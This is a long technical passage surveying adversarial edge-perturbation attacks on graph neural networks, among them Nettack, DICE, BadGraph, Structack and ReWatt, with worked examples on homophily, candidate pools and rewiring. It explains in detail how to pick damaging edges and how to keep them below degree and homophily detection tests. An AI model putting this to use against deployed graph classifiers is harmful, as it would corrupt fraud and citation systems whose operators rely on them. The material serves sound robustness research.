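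But a second layer also brings in the new neighbour's own neighbours. Suppose the two existing neighbours of each class B candidate both contain the words $\{4,5,6\}$, and both of $r$'s contain $\{1,2,3\}$. To keep the sums short, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ now have no neighbour except $t$. After one layer, the scores are $-2$ for $t$, $-3$ for $a$, and $-2$ each for $b$ and $c$. The second layer averages these four numbers, which gives $t$ a final score of $-2.25$.

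If $p$ replaces $b$, the first layer averages $p$ with its two old neighbours and $t$, which gives $(-1+3+3-3)/4 = 0.5$. The target still has $-2$ after the first layer, but its final score becomes $(-2-3-2+0.5)/4 = -1.625$. The edge to $p$ moves the score $0.625$ towards class B, entirely because of $p$'s neighbours.

| New neighbour | Class | Cosine with $t$ | Shift with one layer | Shift with two layers |
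|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | A | 0.67 | 0 | −0.125 |
| $p$ | B | 0.67 | 0 | +0.625 |
| $s$ | B | 0.33 | +0.5 | +0.875 |
| $q$ | B | 0 | +1 | +1.125 |

With two layers, the similar-looking paper $p$ does more than half as much damage as $q$, which shares no words with the target. Papers $p$ and $r$ have the same cosine with $t$ and the same word score, so a test that compares only the two ends of an edge cannot distinguish them, even though $r$ moves the target further into class A.

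The attacker still needs more replacements when using natural-looking edges. None of these single replacements changes the target's class. Replacing both $b$ and $c$ with papers like $q$ brings the score to exactly 0, the boundary between the classes. Using papers like $p$ instead brings it only to $-1$, so the attacker has to replace all three neighbours to reach 0.

### Tests of the explanation

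If averaging causes the damage, a model that mixes less of the neighbours' information into a node should be harder to attack. In the one-layer example, giving the target's own words half the total weight would reduce the shift caused by $q$ from 1 to 0.67. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified GNN on homophilous graphs. They also compared real models that process a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

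In tests on Cora, Nettack could change as many edges as the target node had, and the models were trained on the altered graph. Accuracy on the targets fell from 82.8 to 18.3 per cent for a GCN. For H2GCN and GraphSAGE, two models with separate processing, it fell from about 82 per cent to 38.9 and 36.7 per cent. But for GPR-GNN, which also has separate processing, it fell to 21.7 per cent, hardly better than the GCN. A network that did not use edges stayed at 64.4 per cent. The results mostly support the explanation, but Nettack chose its changes using a linearised GCN, so some of the difference may come from attacks that transfer poorly to other models.

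Liu and colleagues tested whether feature differences help an attacker find damaging edges. A GCN used as a surrogate model blurs these differences because it averages the features of linked nodes. They prove that, on a connected graph, the distance between any two nodes' features shrinks after enough rounds of averaging. They built a surrogate that passes on the original features alongside the averaged ones.

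With a budget of 5 per cent of the edges, the attack with this surrogate reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 68.2 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best earlier attack tested. On Cora the figures were 68.7 and 71.4 per cent, and on Citeseer there was almost no difference. The new surrogate also rescales the averaged features to make nodes more distinct, so the gain may not come from the original features alone.

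### Falling homophily on homophilous graphs

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result directly for a GNN, though a much simplified one. It has two linear layers, each of which takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, as in the example above. Each node's features consist of a signal for its class and a constant background:

$$x_v = \beta\,e_{y_v} + \frac{1-\beta}{C}\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $e_{y_v}$ has a 1 in the position of the node's class and zeros elsewhere, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal. Every node has the same share $h$ of neighbours in its own class, and its other neighbours are spread evenly over the other classes. Nodes near the target all have the same degree $d$. The attacker changes one edge after training, and the model has correctly classified the node at the other end.

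Under these assumptions, changing an edge in a homophilous graph raises the attack loss only if it makes the target's surroundings less homophilous. The attacker has to add an edge to a node of another class or remove one to a node of the same class. Changing the target's own edges raises the loss more than changing edges further away.

To test the theorem, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change one edge for each of 60 random targets and repeated this three times per graph. Across Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, they counted 424 effective changes to targets that the surrogate had initially classified correctly. All 424 reduced homophily, and 423 were additions. Nettack can also delete edges or add edges between nodes of the same class, so the attack's design did not force this result.

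The converse of the theorem is false, because a change can reduce homophily without being an effective attack. In the one-layer example, replacing $b$ with $p$ cuts the label homophily of $t$ from 1 to $2/3$ but does not change the score of $t$.

A simple attack called DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally") shows the same thing on real graphs. Waniek and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to hide people and communities in social networks. As a baseline against GNNs, it deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them, so every change lowers homophily.

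DICE can do much less damage than a gradient-based attack with the same budget. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, compared DICE with their own gradient-based poisoning attack, MetaDist, and allowed each to change 5 per cent of the edges. On Cora, DICE reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.8 to 82.4 per cent, while random changes reduced it to 81.8 per cent and MetaDist to 67.2 per cent. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs, DICE reduced accuracy from 95.2 to 89.0 per cent, while MetaDist reduced it to 68.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues (2022) also found that DICE lowered accuracy on Cora by less than one percentage point.

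DICE may do no better than random changes on Cora because a random new edge usually joins different classes anyway. With seven classes of equal size, it would do so six times out of seven. Where the edges go matters more. A budget of 5 per cent is about 250 edges for some 2,500 nodes, so most nodes receive none, and DICE ignores which nodes are close to a change of class. Peng and Xu designed MetaDist to concentrate on nodes about which the model is uncertain. An attacker gains little by adding edges to nodes that the model classifies with near certainty or already gets wrong.

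### Heterophilous graphs

A model can learn to use the unlike neighbours in a heterophilous graph. In the example where fraudsters rarely connect to each other, having many honest neighbours is evidence that an account is fraudulent. Adding another honest neighbour supports the correct classification, while adding a fraudster weakens it. If there are two classes and the model has learned this pattern, Liu and colleagues' argument holds with the classes swapped. A target with three neighbours of the other class and one of its own is classified with a confidence of 0.75, and adding a same-class edge lowers this to 0.60.

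In the theorem that Zhu and colleagues prove for these graphs, the effect of an edge also depends on the degrees of both ends. A new neighbour with few edges contributes mainly its own features, which reflect its class, while one with many edges contributes mainly the features of its neighbours, which in a heterophilous graph belong to other classes. Connecting the target to a node of its own class that has many edges can therefore bring in mostly misleading information.

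Let $d_a$ be the degree of the node at the other end. If the target has few edges, with $d \le C-2$, only changes that lower homophily increase the attack loss. The same holds for a target with more edges if

$$d_a < \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}.$$

If $d_a$ is at or above this value, the direction reverses, and only changes that raise homophily increase the loss, provided that

$$h < \frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}.$$

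These conditions can be hard to meet. Zhu and colleagues used Snap, a sample of a patent citation network with five classes and a homophily of 0.134. At that level, the direction reverses for a target with 20 edges only if the new neighbour has at least 31 edges, and it never reverses for a target with 11 edges or fewer. The average node in the sample has about five edges. The conditions are easier to meet with two classes and no same-class edges, where a new neighbour with two edges is enough for a target with three.

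Nettack did not use the reversed case. On Snap and on FB100, a Facebook network with two classes and a homophily of 0.531, nearly all the nodes it connected to the targets had one or two edges, and none had more than five. Every effective change added an edge between nodes that the GCN had put in different classes.

The pattern was weaker with the true labels. Only half of the 112 effective edges on FB100 and 33 of the 51 on Snap joined nodes of different true classes. This is not surprising, since the GCN had correctly classified only 56 per cent of the FB100 targets and 31 per cent of the Snap targets before the attack. A defender who measured homophily with the true labels would have missed much of the pattern.

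Work on improving predictions gives some further support for a reversal. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) describes a method that removes edges from a graph before a GNN with fixed weights classifies the nodes. The method removes edges predicted to be inter-class from homophilous graphs, and edges predicted to be same-class from heterophilous ones. Both versions improve accuracy, so same-class edges can be the harmful ones when a graph is heterophilous. However, these edges were already in the graph and, unlike the edges that Nettack added, need not have an endpoint of very low degree.

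An attacker without labels or a surrogate model cannot easily tell which kind of edge will do more harm. *Restricted Black-Box Attacks on Graphs Beyond Homophily* (Lei, Ding and Wei, 2025) studies attackers who have only the features and the edges. Earlier attacks under this restriction either assumed homophily or tried to shift the nodes' representations as far as possible from their original values. The paper shows that both approaches fail on heterophilous graphs.

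A small example shows why the homophily assumption fails. Suppose class A nodes have a feature value of $-1$, class B nodes have $+1$, and every edge joins the two classes. Every class A node then has a neighbour average of $+1$ and every class B node has an average of $-1$, so the averages separate the classes perfectly even though homophily is zero. An attacker who assumes homophily would connect a class A node to another class B node, which would leave its average at $+1$. If the node has three neighbours, connecting it to another class A node instead would lower its average to $+0.5$, closer to class B's.

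Lei and colleagues therefore use distances between nodes as the attack's objective, to make nodes harder to distinguish. A related measure in *What Is Missing In Homophily?* (2024) averages each node's neighbours, then divides the distance between nodes of the same class by the distance between nodes of different classes. A low ratio means a model can separate the classes easily, whether or not the graph is homophilous. Computing the ratio requires labels, which the attackers studied by Lei and colleagues do not have.

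The method, HetAttack, worked on synthetic and real graphs with varying levels of homophily. It needed neither the labels nor the victim model, yet its reported performance was comparable to that of white-box attacks that did not know which nodes the victim used for training. For heterophilous graphs, the distance between averaged features is therefore a better guide to damage than the similarity of the two nodes an edge joins.

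### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on homophilous graphs still finds that damaging edges join different classes. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, score a possible new edge between the target $t$ and a node $v$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_t+1)(\tilde d_v+1)}}\;\text{DIS}(t,v).$$

The fraction is the weight that a GCN would give the new neighbour, with $\tilde d$ counting the self-edge as before. $\text{DIS}$ measures the difference between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN assigns to the two nodes. An edge scores highly if the new neighbour is unlike the target and has few edges.

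Adding the highest-scoring edges, as many as the target already had, succeeded against a GCN for 74.7 per cent of targets in Cora, 62.2 in Citeseer and 90.7 in Pubmed. When Fang and colleagues instead shortlisted high-scoring edges and chose among them by their effect on the surrogate's prediction, the rates rose to 93.6, 93.4 and 98.0 per cent. Dissimilarity and degree thus account for much of an edge's effect, but an attacker still does better by also testing the shortlisted edges on a surrogate model.

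None of the chosen nodes on Cora and Pubmed, and at most 1 per cent on Citeseer, shared the target's class. A random choice among three equal classes, as on Pubmed, would give about 33 per cent. The chosen nodes averaged between 1.2 and 1.9 edges, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for all nodes. On Cora, only about 31 per cent of them belonged to the class that the model ranked second most likely for the target, so the most damaging class is often a different one.

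These figures make the attack's choice of unlike nodes look freer than it was. Fang and colleagues allowed only additions, tested only homophilous graphs and shortlisted nodes by dissimilarity and degree, so few same-class nodes could have reached the final selection. Zhu and colleagues' earlier Nettack results are better evidence on this point because Nettack used no such shortlist.

Newer attacks that can either add or delete edges also still usually add them. GOttack, a 2025 attack that selects nodes by their position in the graph's structure, mainly adds edges, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), a paper on explaining GNN predictions. This does not imply that the added edges join nodes of different classes.

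The evidence is indirect for the newest gradient-based attacks. Like earlier attacks, MetaDist adds or deletes whichever edge has the strongest gradient, so the reasons for preferring inter-class additions still apply. But Peng and Xu report only the resulting accuracy, not how many of the new edges join different classes. MetaDist also puts more weight on uncertain nodes, which often have neighbours from several classes. When $n_1$ and $n_2$ are nearly equal, adding an edge has almost no advantage over deleting one under label propagation, so MetaDist could plausibly delete more edges than earlier attacks do.

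## Candidate pools and top-k selection

An attacker who ranks every possible edge by damage mostly gets edges between unlike nodes. One way to change this is to first restrict the endpoints to a candidate pool, usually the $k$ nodes with the highest values of some score, and then look for the most damaging edge within that pool. This also leaves far fewer edges to examine. Scoring by feature similarity selects endpoints that look natural, while scoring by dissimilarity selects endpoints that are likely to do harm.

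### The procedure

To choose one new edge for a target $t$, the attacker takes four steps:

1. List the nodes that share no edge with the target, $C = V \setminus (\mathcal N(t) \cup \{t\})$, where $V$ is the set of all nodes.
2. Give each node $v$ in $C$ a score $s(v)$, such as its cosine similarity with the target.
3. Sort the nodes by score and keep the first $k$. These form the pool $P_k$.
4. Calculate the attack loss for each node in the pool as if its edge to the target existed, and add the edge with the highest loss:

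$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in P_k}\; \mathcal L\bigl(A^{+tv}\bigr),$$

where $A^{+tv}$ is the adjacency matrix with the edge between $t$ and $v$ added.

To add more edges, the attacker repeats the last step with the remaining nodes. Scores that use only the features of the two nodes stay valid, but scores that depend on the target's neighbours change with each added edge. An attacker who also deletes edges needs a second pool, drawn from the target's current neighbours. *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on heterogeneous graphs (graphs with several types of nodes or edges), builds separate pools for deletions and additions and uses gradients from a surrogate model to choose from them.

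### What the score compares

The simplest score compares a candidate only with the target. The attacker can instead compare it with the target's current neighbours, using $\cos(r_t, x_v)$, where $r_t$ is the degree-weighted sum from node-centric homophily. The attacker can also compare GNN embeddings, which already contain information about each node's surroundings.

The table applies all three to the example graph, using the neighbours assumed in the previous section's two-layer calculation. The embeddings come from one round of plain averaging over a node and its neighbours. The last column repeats how far each candidate moves the target towards class B when it replaces $b$.

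| Candidate | Class | Cosine with $t$ | Cosine with $t$'s neighbours | Cosine after one round of averaging | Shift towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | A | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.94 | −0.125 |
| $p$ | B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.42 | +0.625 |
| $s$ | B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | +0.875 |
| $q$ | B | 0 | 0.26 | 0.19 | +1.125 |

Only the embeddings separate $p$ from $r$, because the two papers have raw features equally similar to those of $t$ and differ mainly in their neighbours. Ranking the candidates by embedding similarity exactly reverses their ranking by damage, so embeddings suit an attacker who wants to do damage. But they are a poor guide for an attacker who wants to pass a test on raw features, because they rate $p$ as much less similar to $t$ than such a test would.

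The planned deletion can also change the ranking. If the attacker plans to delete the edge to $b$ and compares candidates only with $a$ and $c$, the cosines are 0.73 for $r$, 0.55 for both $p$ and $s$, and 0.18 for $q$. Paper $s$ now looks as natural as $p$, although it shares only one word with the target.

### How much computation a shortlist saves

On Cora, a target with four edges has 2,703 possible new neighbours. With $k = 5$, the attacker calculates the attack loss for only five of them. The attacker still has to score all 2,703, but each cosine similarity takes much less computation than running a surrogate model or querying a language model.

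If the attacker considers every node as a target, top-k selection removes more pairs as the graph grows. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and OGBN-Arxiv has about 14.3 billion. Keeping five candidates per node reduces these to at most 13,540 and 846,715 pairs.

A shortlist reduces the search even more when the attacker wants the best combination of edges. According to Fang and colleagues, a search for $\Delta$ new edges in a graph of $n$ nodes can involve up to nearly $\binom{n}{\Delta}$ combinations. For five edges on Cora, a shortlist of 20 nodes reduces this number from roughly $10^{15}$ to 15,504. Fang and colleagues' simplest method needs no search because it adds the $\Delta$ top-ranked edges without testing them on a surrogate. The reduction is smaller for a greedy attack such as Nettack, which never examines all combinations. With a shortlist, such an attack evaluates $k$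 additions per step instead of nearly $n$.

Some attacks use a shortlist mainly for this reason. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes an attack that aims to reduce accuracy across the whole graph. The attacker first selects the nodes that are easiest to attack, then picks the most promising "anchors", the nodes at the other end of each added or deleted edge, and searches greedily among them.

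### Most similar or least similar

Suppose the attacker ranks the four candidates by their cosine with $t$ and sets $k = 2$. The two most similar candidates are $p$ and $r$. Only $p$ belongs to another class, so the attack objective selects it, which moves the target by 0.625. If the pool instead holds the two least similar candidates, $q$ and $s$, both belong to class B and the objective selects $q$, which moves the target by 1.125. Choosing from the most similar candidates therefore reduces the damage by 44 per cent in this example, but the target's node-centric homophily stays at 0.93 instead of falling to 0.75.

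Ranking by similarity may leave no useful node in the pool. If another class A paper had the same words as $t$, it would push $p$ or $r$ out of the pool, and the attacker might have only class A papers left.

An attacker can avoid this by removing nodes of the target's own class before ranking. In the example, the pool then contains $p$ and $s$, and the objective selects $s$, which does more damage than $p$ but shares only one word with the target. The filter also depends on predicted labels, so if the surrogate wrongly puts $p$ in class A, the filter removes the only candidate that both looks natural and does damage.

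Both rankings rely on the graph being homophilous, since an unlike neighbour can support the correct classification in a heterophilous graph.

### The effect of a small or large k

When candidates are ranked by similarity, $k$ limits how unnatural the new edge may look. At $k = 2$, the objective selects $p$, with a cosine of 0.67. At $k = 3$ it selects $s$, with a cosine of 0.33, and at $k = 4$ it selects $q$, which shares no words with the target. Enlarging the pool cannot lower the highest surrogate loss available for a single edge, because every earlier candidate remains in it, but a victim model may react differently.

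When candidates are ranked by dissimilarity, $q$ comes first and also does the most damage, so the value of $k$ makes no difference in the example. A larger pool helps only when the top-ranked candidate does not do the most damage, for instance because the least similar node has so many edges that a GCN gives it little weight.

A fixed $k$ doesn't guarantee a fixed level of similarity. A paper on a popular topic may have hundreds of close matches, while the fifth most similar paper to an unusual one may have little in common with it. The attacker can set a minimum similarity instead, but the pool may then be empty for some targets. Using both limits avoids unnatural edges but leaves some targets unattacked.

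The required size of a similarity-ranked pool also depends on the features. In Pubmed, Ma and colleagues found that 75.7 per cent of a node's closest nodes share its label with word features, and 93.4 per cent with E5-Large. If these rates applied independently to each node, about 25 per cent of five-node pools would contain no node of another class under the word features, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of 20-node pools. Under E5-Large, the figures would be about 71 and 26 per cent. Real pools will vary more between targets than this calculation assumes, because papers on the border between two topics have more near neighbours from the other class.

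Few studies measure the effect of $k$ directly. Fang and colleagues' attack succeeded more often when they used a surrogate to choose edges from a shortlist than when they added the top-ranked edges, so some choice helps. But their ranking favours dissimilar nodes, so the result is weak evidence of how fast damage grows with $k$ when the attacker ranks by similarity.

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also suggests that a simple score cannot replace the attack objective. On Citeseer, with one edge changed after training, their baseline that selects nodes by degree and features caused a GCN to misclassify 15.2 per cent of targets, compared with 23.5 to 34.5 per cent for the six attacks that use a model.

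### BadGraph

*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BadGraph, an attack that ranks candidates by dissimilarity. It is designed for graphs whose nodes carry text and for attackers who know nothing about the victim model. It changes both edges and text after the victim is trained.

The attacker first computes an embedding for every node with their own GNN. For each target, the attacker keeps as candidates the five nodes whose embeddings have the lowest cosine similarity to the target's. The attacker then gives a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, the texts of the target and its neighbours, and prompts it to explain why they are linked and to name the neighbour most relevant to the target. The attacker deletes the edge to that neighbour. The language model also picks the candidate least related to the target, and the attacker adds an edge between the two.

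To change the text, the language model takes a keyword from the new neighbour's title and rewrites the target's title to include it. The whole attack uses two queries per target and costs about $0.0009 in fees.

BadGraph therefore has no step that estimates damage. The language model selects by dissimilarity from a pool that the attacker already selected by dissimilarity, so its choice among the five probably matters less than the pool. Some of the paper's results on Cora support this. When the victim was GraphSAGE, accuracy after the full attack stayed between 39.6 and 39.9 per cent with three language models. Replacing the GNN that produces the embeddings changed accuracy much more, from 39.9 to 54.1 per cent in one case. For two of the other three victim GNNs in both tests, however, replacing either the language model or the embedding GNN made a difference of only 3 to 4 points.

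The next table shows percentage accuracy on Cora's target nodes, with features from SBERT, a model that turns sentences into embeddings. GIN and TAGCN are GNNs that combine neighbours' features differently from a GCN, and R-GCN is a GCN variant designed to resist attacks.

| Victim model | No attack | Random edge changes | BadGraph, edges only | BadGraph, text only | BadGraph, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
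| GCN | 87.11 | 79.04 | 78.07 | 80.15 | 56.00 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.00 | 76.00 | 70.15 | 64.30 | 39.93 |
| GIN | 85.70 | 75.33 | 76.00 | 77.70 | 47.04 |
| TAGCN | 88.22 | 76.74 | 83.26 | 79.04 | 51.19 |
| R-GCN | 87.33 | 76.00 | 79.11 | 80.30 | 56.67 |

BadGraph's edge changes alone are hardly better than random ones against the GCN, and are worse than random against three of the other four models. Most of the full attack's strength comes from combining edge and text changes. Against the GCN, the edge changes lower accuracy by 9 points and the text changes by 7, but together they lower it by 31.

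The two kinds of change work best when both use the same new neighbour. When Chen, Wang and colleagues took the keyword from a different node, the attack was weaker, with accuracy after it rising from 56.0 to 63.9 per cent for the GCN and from 39.9 to 62.6 per cent for GraphSAGE.

BadGraph's edge changes work better on larger graphs. Averaged over victim models, they lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 points more than random changes did in all six tests on OGBN-Arxiv and OGBN-Products (a graph of products with their names as text). On Cora, they lowered accuracy more than random changes with only one of three kinds of features. With simple TF-IDF features, random changes reduced accuracy to 74.1 per cent, while BadGraph's reduced it to 78.9 per cent.

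Chen, Wang and colleagues describe their random baseline only as a strategy that changes edges at random, and cite Zügner and colleagues for it. In the original version, the attacker repeatedly connects the target to a random node of a different class. This is stronger than picking any node at random because it uses labels to add only inter-class edges. But Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the code from a public benchmark collection, and that implementation may work differently.

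The baseline could also make up to two edge changes per node in any combination, while BadGraph always makes one addition and one deletion. Under label propagation, a target with three neighbours, all of its own class, has a confidence of 0.67 after one rewiring but only 0.60 after two inter-class additions. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of ranking by dissimilarity. A cleaner test would keep BadGraph's deletion and choose only the new neighbour at random.

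### BadGraph's claim of stealth

Chen, Wang and colleagues present BadGraph as stealthy because it hardly changes the graph's homophily. When they attacked up to 1,500 nodes in OGBN-Arxiv, the mean similarity of linked nodes fell from 0.8184 to 0.8181, while a language model's accuracy in classifying the target papers fell from 64.6 to 22.6 per cent.

The average could hardly have moved more. Two changes for each of 1,500 targets make 3,000 changes, or 0.26 per cent of the graph's 1,166,243 edges. Suppose every deleted edge had joined two identical nodes and every new edge joined two nodes with a similarity of zero. The edge changes would then have lowered the average by

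$$\frac{1{,}500}{1{,}166{,}243} \approx 0.0013,$$

to 0.8171. An attacker who chose the most conspicuous edges possible would still appear to leave homophily almost unchanged.

The same figures suggest that the individual changes are quite noticeable. A fall of 0.0003 in the average means that the total similarity across all edges fell by about 350, or 0.23 per target (between about 0.16 and 0.31, allowing for rounding). Part of this loss may come from the rewritten titles, which also alter the target's similarity to its old neighbours. Compared with a typical edge similarity of 0.82, a loss of this size could stand out when a defender examines one node, but it barely changes an average over more than a million edges.

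A theoretical result in the paper has the same weakness. It bounds the change in homophily by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the share of edges changed and the other to the largest shift in a text's embedding that edits within the text budget can cause. The bound is small when the attacker changes few edges and little text, and it would apply equally to random changes with the same budgets.

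Better evidence comes from Cora, where the paper compares the whole distribution of edge similarities before and after the attack. BadGraph shifted this distribution less than WTGIA, an attack that adds fake nodes with generated text. But WTGIA makes a different kind of change, so the comparison does not show that BadGraph's edges look natural.

The paper's worked example suggests that anyone reading the target's reference list would notice the two edge changes it describes. The target is a paper on separating mixed signals by maximising information. The language model chooses to delete the target's link to "An information-maximisation approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution" and add a link to "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming".

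### Structack

An attacker who cannot see node features can rank nodes by their position in the graph instead. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees only the edges, adds new ones before training, and tries to lower a GNN's accuracy across the whole graph.

Structack first shortlists nodes by centrality, a measure of how prominent a node is in the graph. The simplest measure is the node's number of edges. For a budget of $\Delta$ new edges, the attacker takes the $2\Delta$ least central nodes and splits them into two equal groups. The attacker then pairs each node in one group with a node in the other, minimizing the pairs' total similarity, and joins each pair with an edge. On Cora, a budget of 5 per cent means 253 edges and 506 shortlisted nodes, which leaves about 64,000 pairs to compare instead of 3.1 million.

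"Similarity" here means closeness in the graph. Hussain and colleagues measured it in three ways: the shortest path between two nodes, the number of paths between them with short paths counting more, and the density of edges between their communities. In a homophilous graph, nodes that are far apart usually belong to different communities and often to different classes, so distance can partly substitute for the missing labels.

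The attacker finds the pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, which minimises the total similarity over all pairs. Always joining the least similar pair first can give a higher total. Suppose $u_1$ has similarities of 0.1 with $w_1$ and 0.2 with $w_2$, while $u_2$ has similarities of 0.2 with $w_1$ and 0.9 with $w_2$. Joining $u_1$ to $w_1$ first leaves $u_2$ with $w_2$, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm joins $u_1$ to $w_2$ and $u_2$ to $w_1$, for a total of 0.4.

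Structack selects nodes with few edges because a GCN gives such neighbours more weight, and Hussain and colleagues show that this still holds for a linearised GCN with several layers. In their experiments, choosing low-degree nodes contributed more to the damage than pairing dissimilar ones. Choosing nodes by low degree and pairing them at random did better than about half of the other combinations they tested.

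With a budget of 5 per cent, the seven best versions of Structack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.4 per cent to between 78.4 and 79.0 per cent. Random additions reduced it to 80.6 per cent, and Metattack, which also uses features and labels, reduced it to 76.8 per cent. On PolBlogs, the best version of Structack reduced accuracy to 75.3 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for Metattack. On Citeseer, Structack lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the strongest attack with access to features and labels lowered it by 8.

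Structack needs very little computation. On Pubmed, its fastest version took 1.7 minutes, while PGD, a gradient-based attack, took 26 hours. Metattack had not finished after three weeks.

Structack was also easier to detect than most of the other attacks. Hussain and colleagues called an attack unnoticeable if a statistical test found no significant change in either the nodes' degrees or their clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. On Cora, Structack passed only with budgets of up to 0.75 or 1 per cent of the edges, depending on the version, while random additions passed with up to 2.5 per cent and PGD with up to 7.5 per cent. The accuracy figures for Structack above therefore come from attacks that would fail this test. The test does not compare features, so it does not measure whether the linked papers have similar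 content.

### Other ways to build the pool

Structural role is another possible criterion. *ATEX-CF* uses GOttack to find candidate edges to add. GOttack groups nodes by orbit, the role a node plays in its immediate surroundings, such as the centre of a star. It assumes that nodes with the same role often influence the target's classification in similar ways. *ATEX-CF* adds these candidates to a pool of possible deletions and searches only within the combined set. Selecting by orbit does not itself require the two ends of a new edge to have similar features.

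An attacker can also limit the pool to the target's neighbourhood. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that adds a new node and connects it only to the target and the target's direct neighbours. For an average node in Cora, that gives a pool of about five nodes. The paper argues that this implicitly preserves homophily because neighbouring nodes tend to be alike. This argument covers only the similarity between the nodes that receive the new edges, so whether the edges look natural still depends on the features the attacker gives the new node.

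For rewiring between existing nodes, the nearest equivalent is a pool of nodes two steps from the target, as in ReWatt. In a homophilous graph, most of these nodes probably share the target's class, so the attacker would face the same shortage of useful candidates as when ranking by feature similarity.

An attacker can also apply similarity after searching for damaging edge changes. *AGSOA* (2024) generates edge changes using gradients averaged over the steps of the attack. A separate module then adjusts the graph according to the target's similarity to other nodes, to make the attack less visible. An attacker can also filter a shortlist with a noticeability measure that depends on more than the two nodes an edge connects.

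## Rewiring: pairing each deletion with an addition

Adding edges raises the target node's degree, even when the new neighbors look natural. For example, a paper with four citations has seven after an attacker adds three to papers on the same topic. Rewiring keeps the target's degree the same because the attacker deletes one of its edges for every edge added.

### What rewiring preserves

A rewiring leaves the graph's number of edges and the target's degree unchanged, but the old neighbour loses an edge and the new one gains one. If the old neighbour had exactly one more edge than the new one, the two swap degrees and the graph's degree distribution stays the same. In the example graph, the attacker deletes the edge from $t$ to $b$, which has three edges, and connects $t$ to a candidate that has two. A degree test like Nettack's then detects nothing, even if the attacker chooses $q$, which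 shares no words with $t$.

The degrees will rarely match this closely. The most damaging new neighbours tend to have few edges, and a node with one edge has two after the rewiring. A defender who compares each node with an older copy of the graph would see that the old neighbour lost an edge and the new one gained an edge.

An attacker can preserve every node's degree with a double swap, which deletes the edges $t$–$b$ and $p$–$w$, where $w$ is a neighbor of $p$, and adds $t$–$p$ and $b$–$w$. This uses four units of the budget instead of two. In a homophilous graph, it also tends to create two inter-class edges, since $b$ probably shares the target's class and $w$ probably shares $p$'s.

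Keeping the target's degree fixed also changes what happens inside a GCN. An added edge reduces the weight of every existing neighbour, while a rewiring leaves those weights alone and replaces one term of the sum. In the first layer, before the learned weights, the target's row changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t}}\left(\frac{x_p}{\sqrt{\tilde d_p+1}} - \frac{x_b}{\sqrt{\tilde d_b}}\right),$$

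where the degrees include self-edges and are those before the attack. In the example, $\tilde d_t = \tilde d_b = 4$ and $\tilde d_p = 3$, so the change is $(x_p - x_b)/4$. Papers $b = \{1,2,4\}$ and $p = \{1,2,6\}$ differ in one word each, so the only effect is that word 6 takes the place of word 4.

### The effect on homophily

Rewiring does not preserve homophily. Suppose a graph has a label homophily of 0.81 and the attacker adds inter-class edges equal to 5 per cent of its existing edges. Homophily falls to $0.81/1.05 \approx 0.77$. If the attacker instead replaces 5 per cent of the graph's edges, all of them same-class, with inter-class edges, homophily falls to $0.81 - 0.05 = 0.76$.

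That comparison makes rewiring look slightly worse than it is, because each swap uses two units of the budget. With equal budgets, rewiring changes the graph's homophily less than adding edges does.

| Change | Budget used, as a share of edges | Label homophily afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete same-class edges | 5% | 0.80 |
| Swap 2.5% of edges | 5% | 0.785 |
| Add inter-class edges | 5% | 0.77 |
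| Swap 5% of edges | 10% | 0.76 |
| Add inter-class edges | 10% | 0.74 |

The same holds for a single node. A target with four neighbours, all of its own class, has a homophily of 0.75 after one rewiring and 0.67 after two additions. But one rewiring lowers homophily more than one addition, which would leave it at 0.80.

An attacker can keep label homophily constant by swapping one inter-class edge for another. Under label propagation with two classes, this also leaves the target's confidence unchanged. With a GNN, the swap can still harm the prediction if the new neighbour's features or surroundings are more misleading than the old one's.

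### ReWatt

The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) traces random rewiring to 2018 work by Dai and colleagues and notes that this simple method can cause substantial classification errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues then proposed ReWatt, an attack that learns which edges to rewire, in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (2019). They published a revised version as *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (2021).

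ReWatt targets models that classify whole graphs. Each rewiring replaces an edge $v_1$–$v_2$ with an edge from $v_1$ to a node $v_3$ two steps away. Only $v_1$ is certain to keep its degree, although the 2024 survey describes the rewiring as preserving the degrees of the nodes.

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Three small networks make the choices in turn. One picks an existing edge, another decides which of its ends is $v_1$, and the last picks $v_3$ from the nodes two steps away. The probability of a rewiring $a$ in a graph $s$ is the product

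$$p(a \mid s) = p_{\text{edge}}(e \mid s)\; p_{\text{first}}(v_1 \mid e, s)\; p_{\text{third}}(v_3 \mid v_1, e, s).$$

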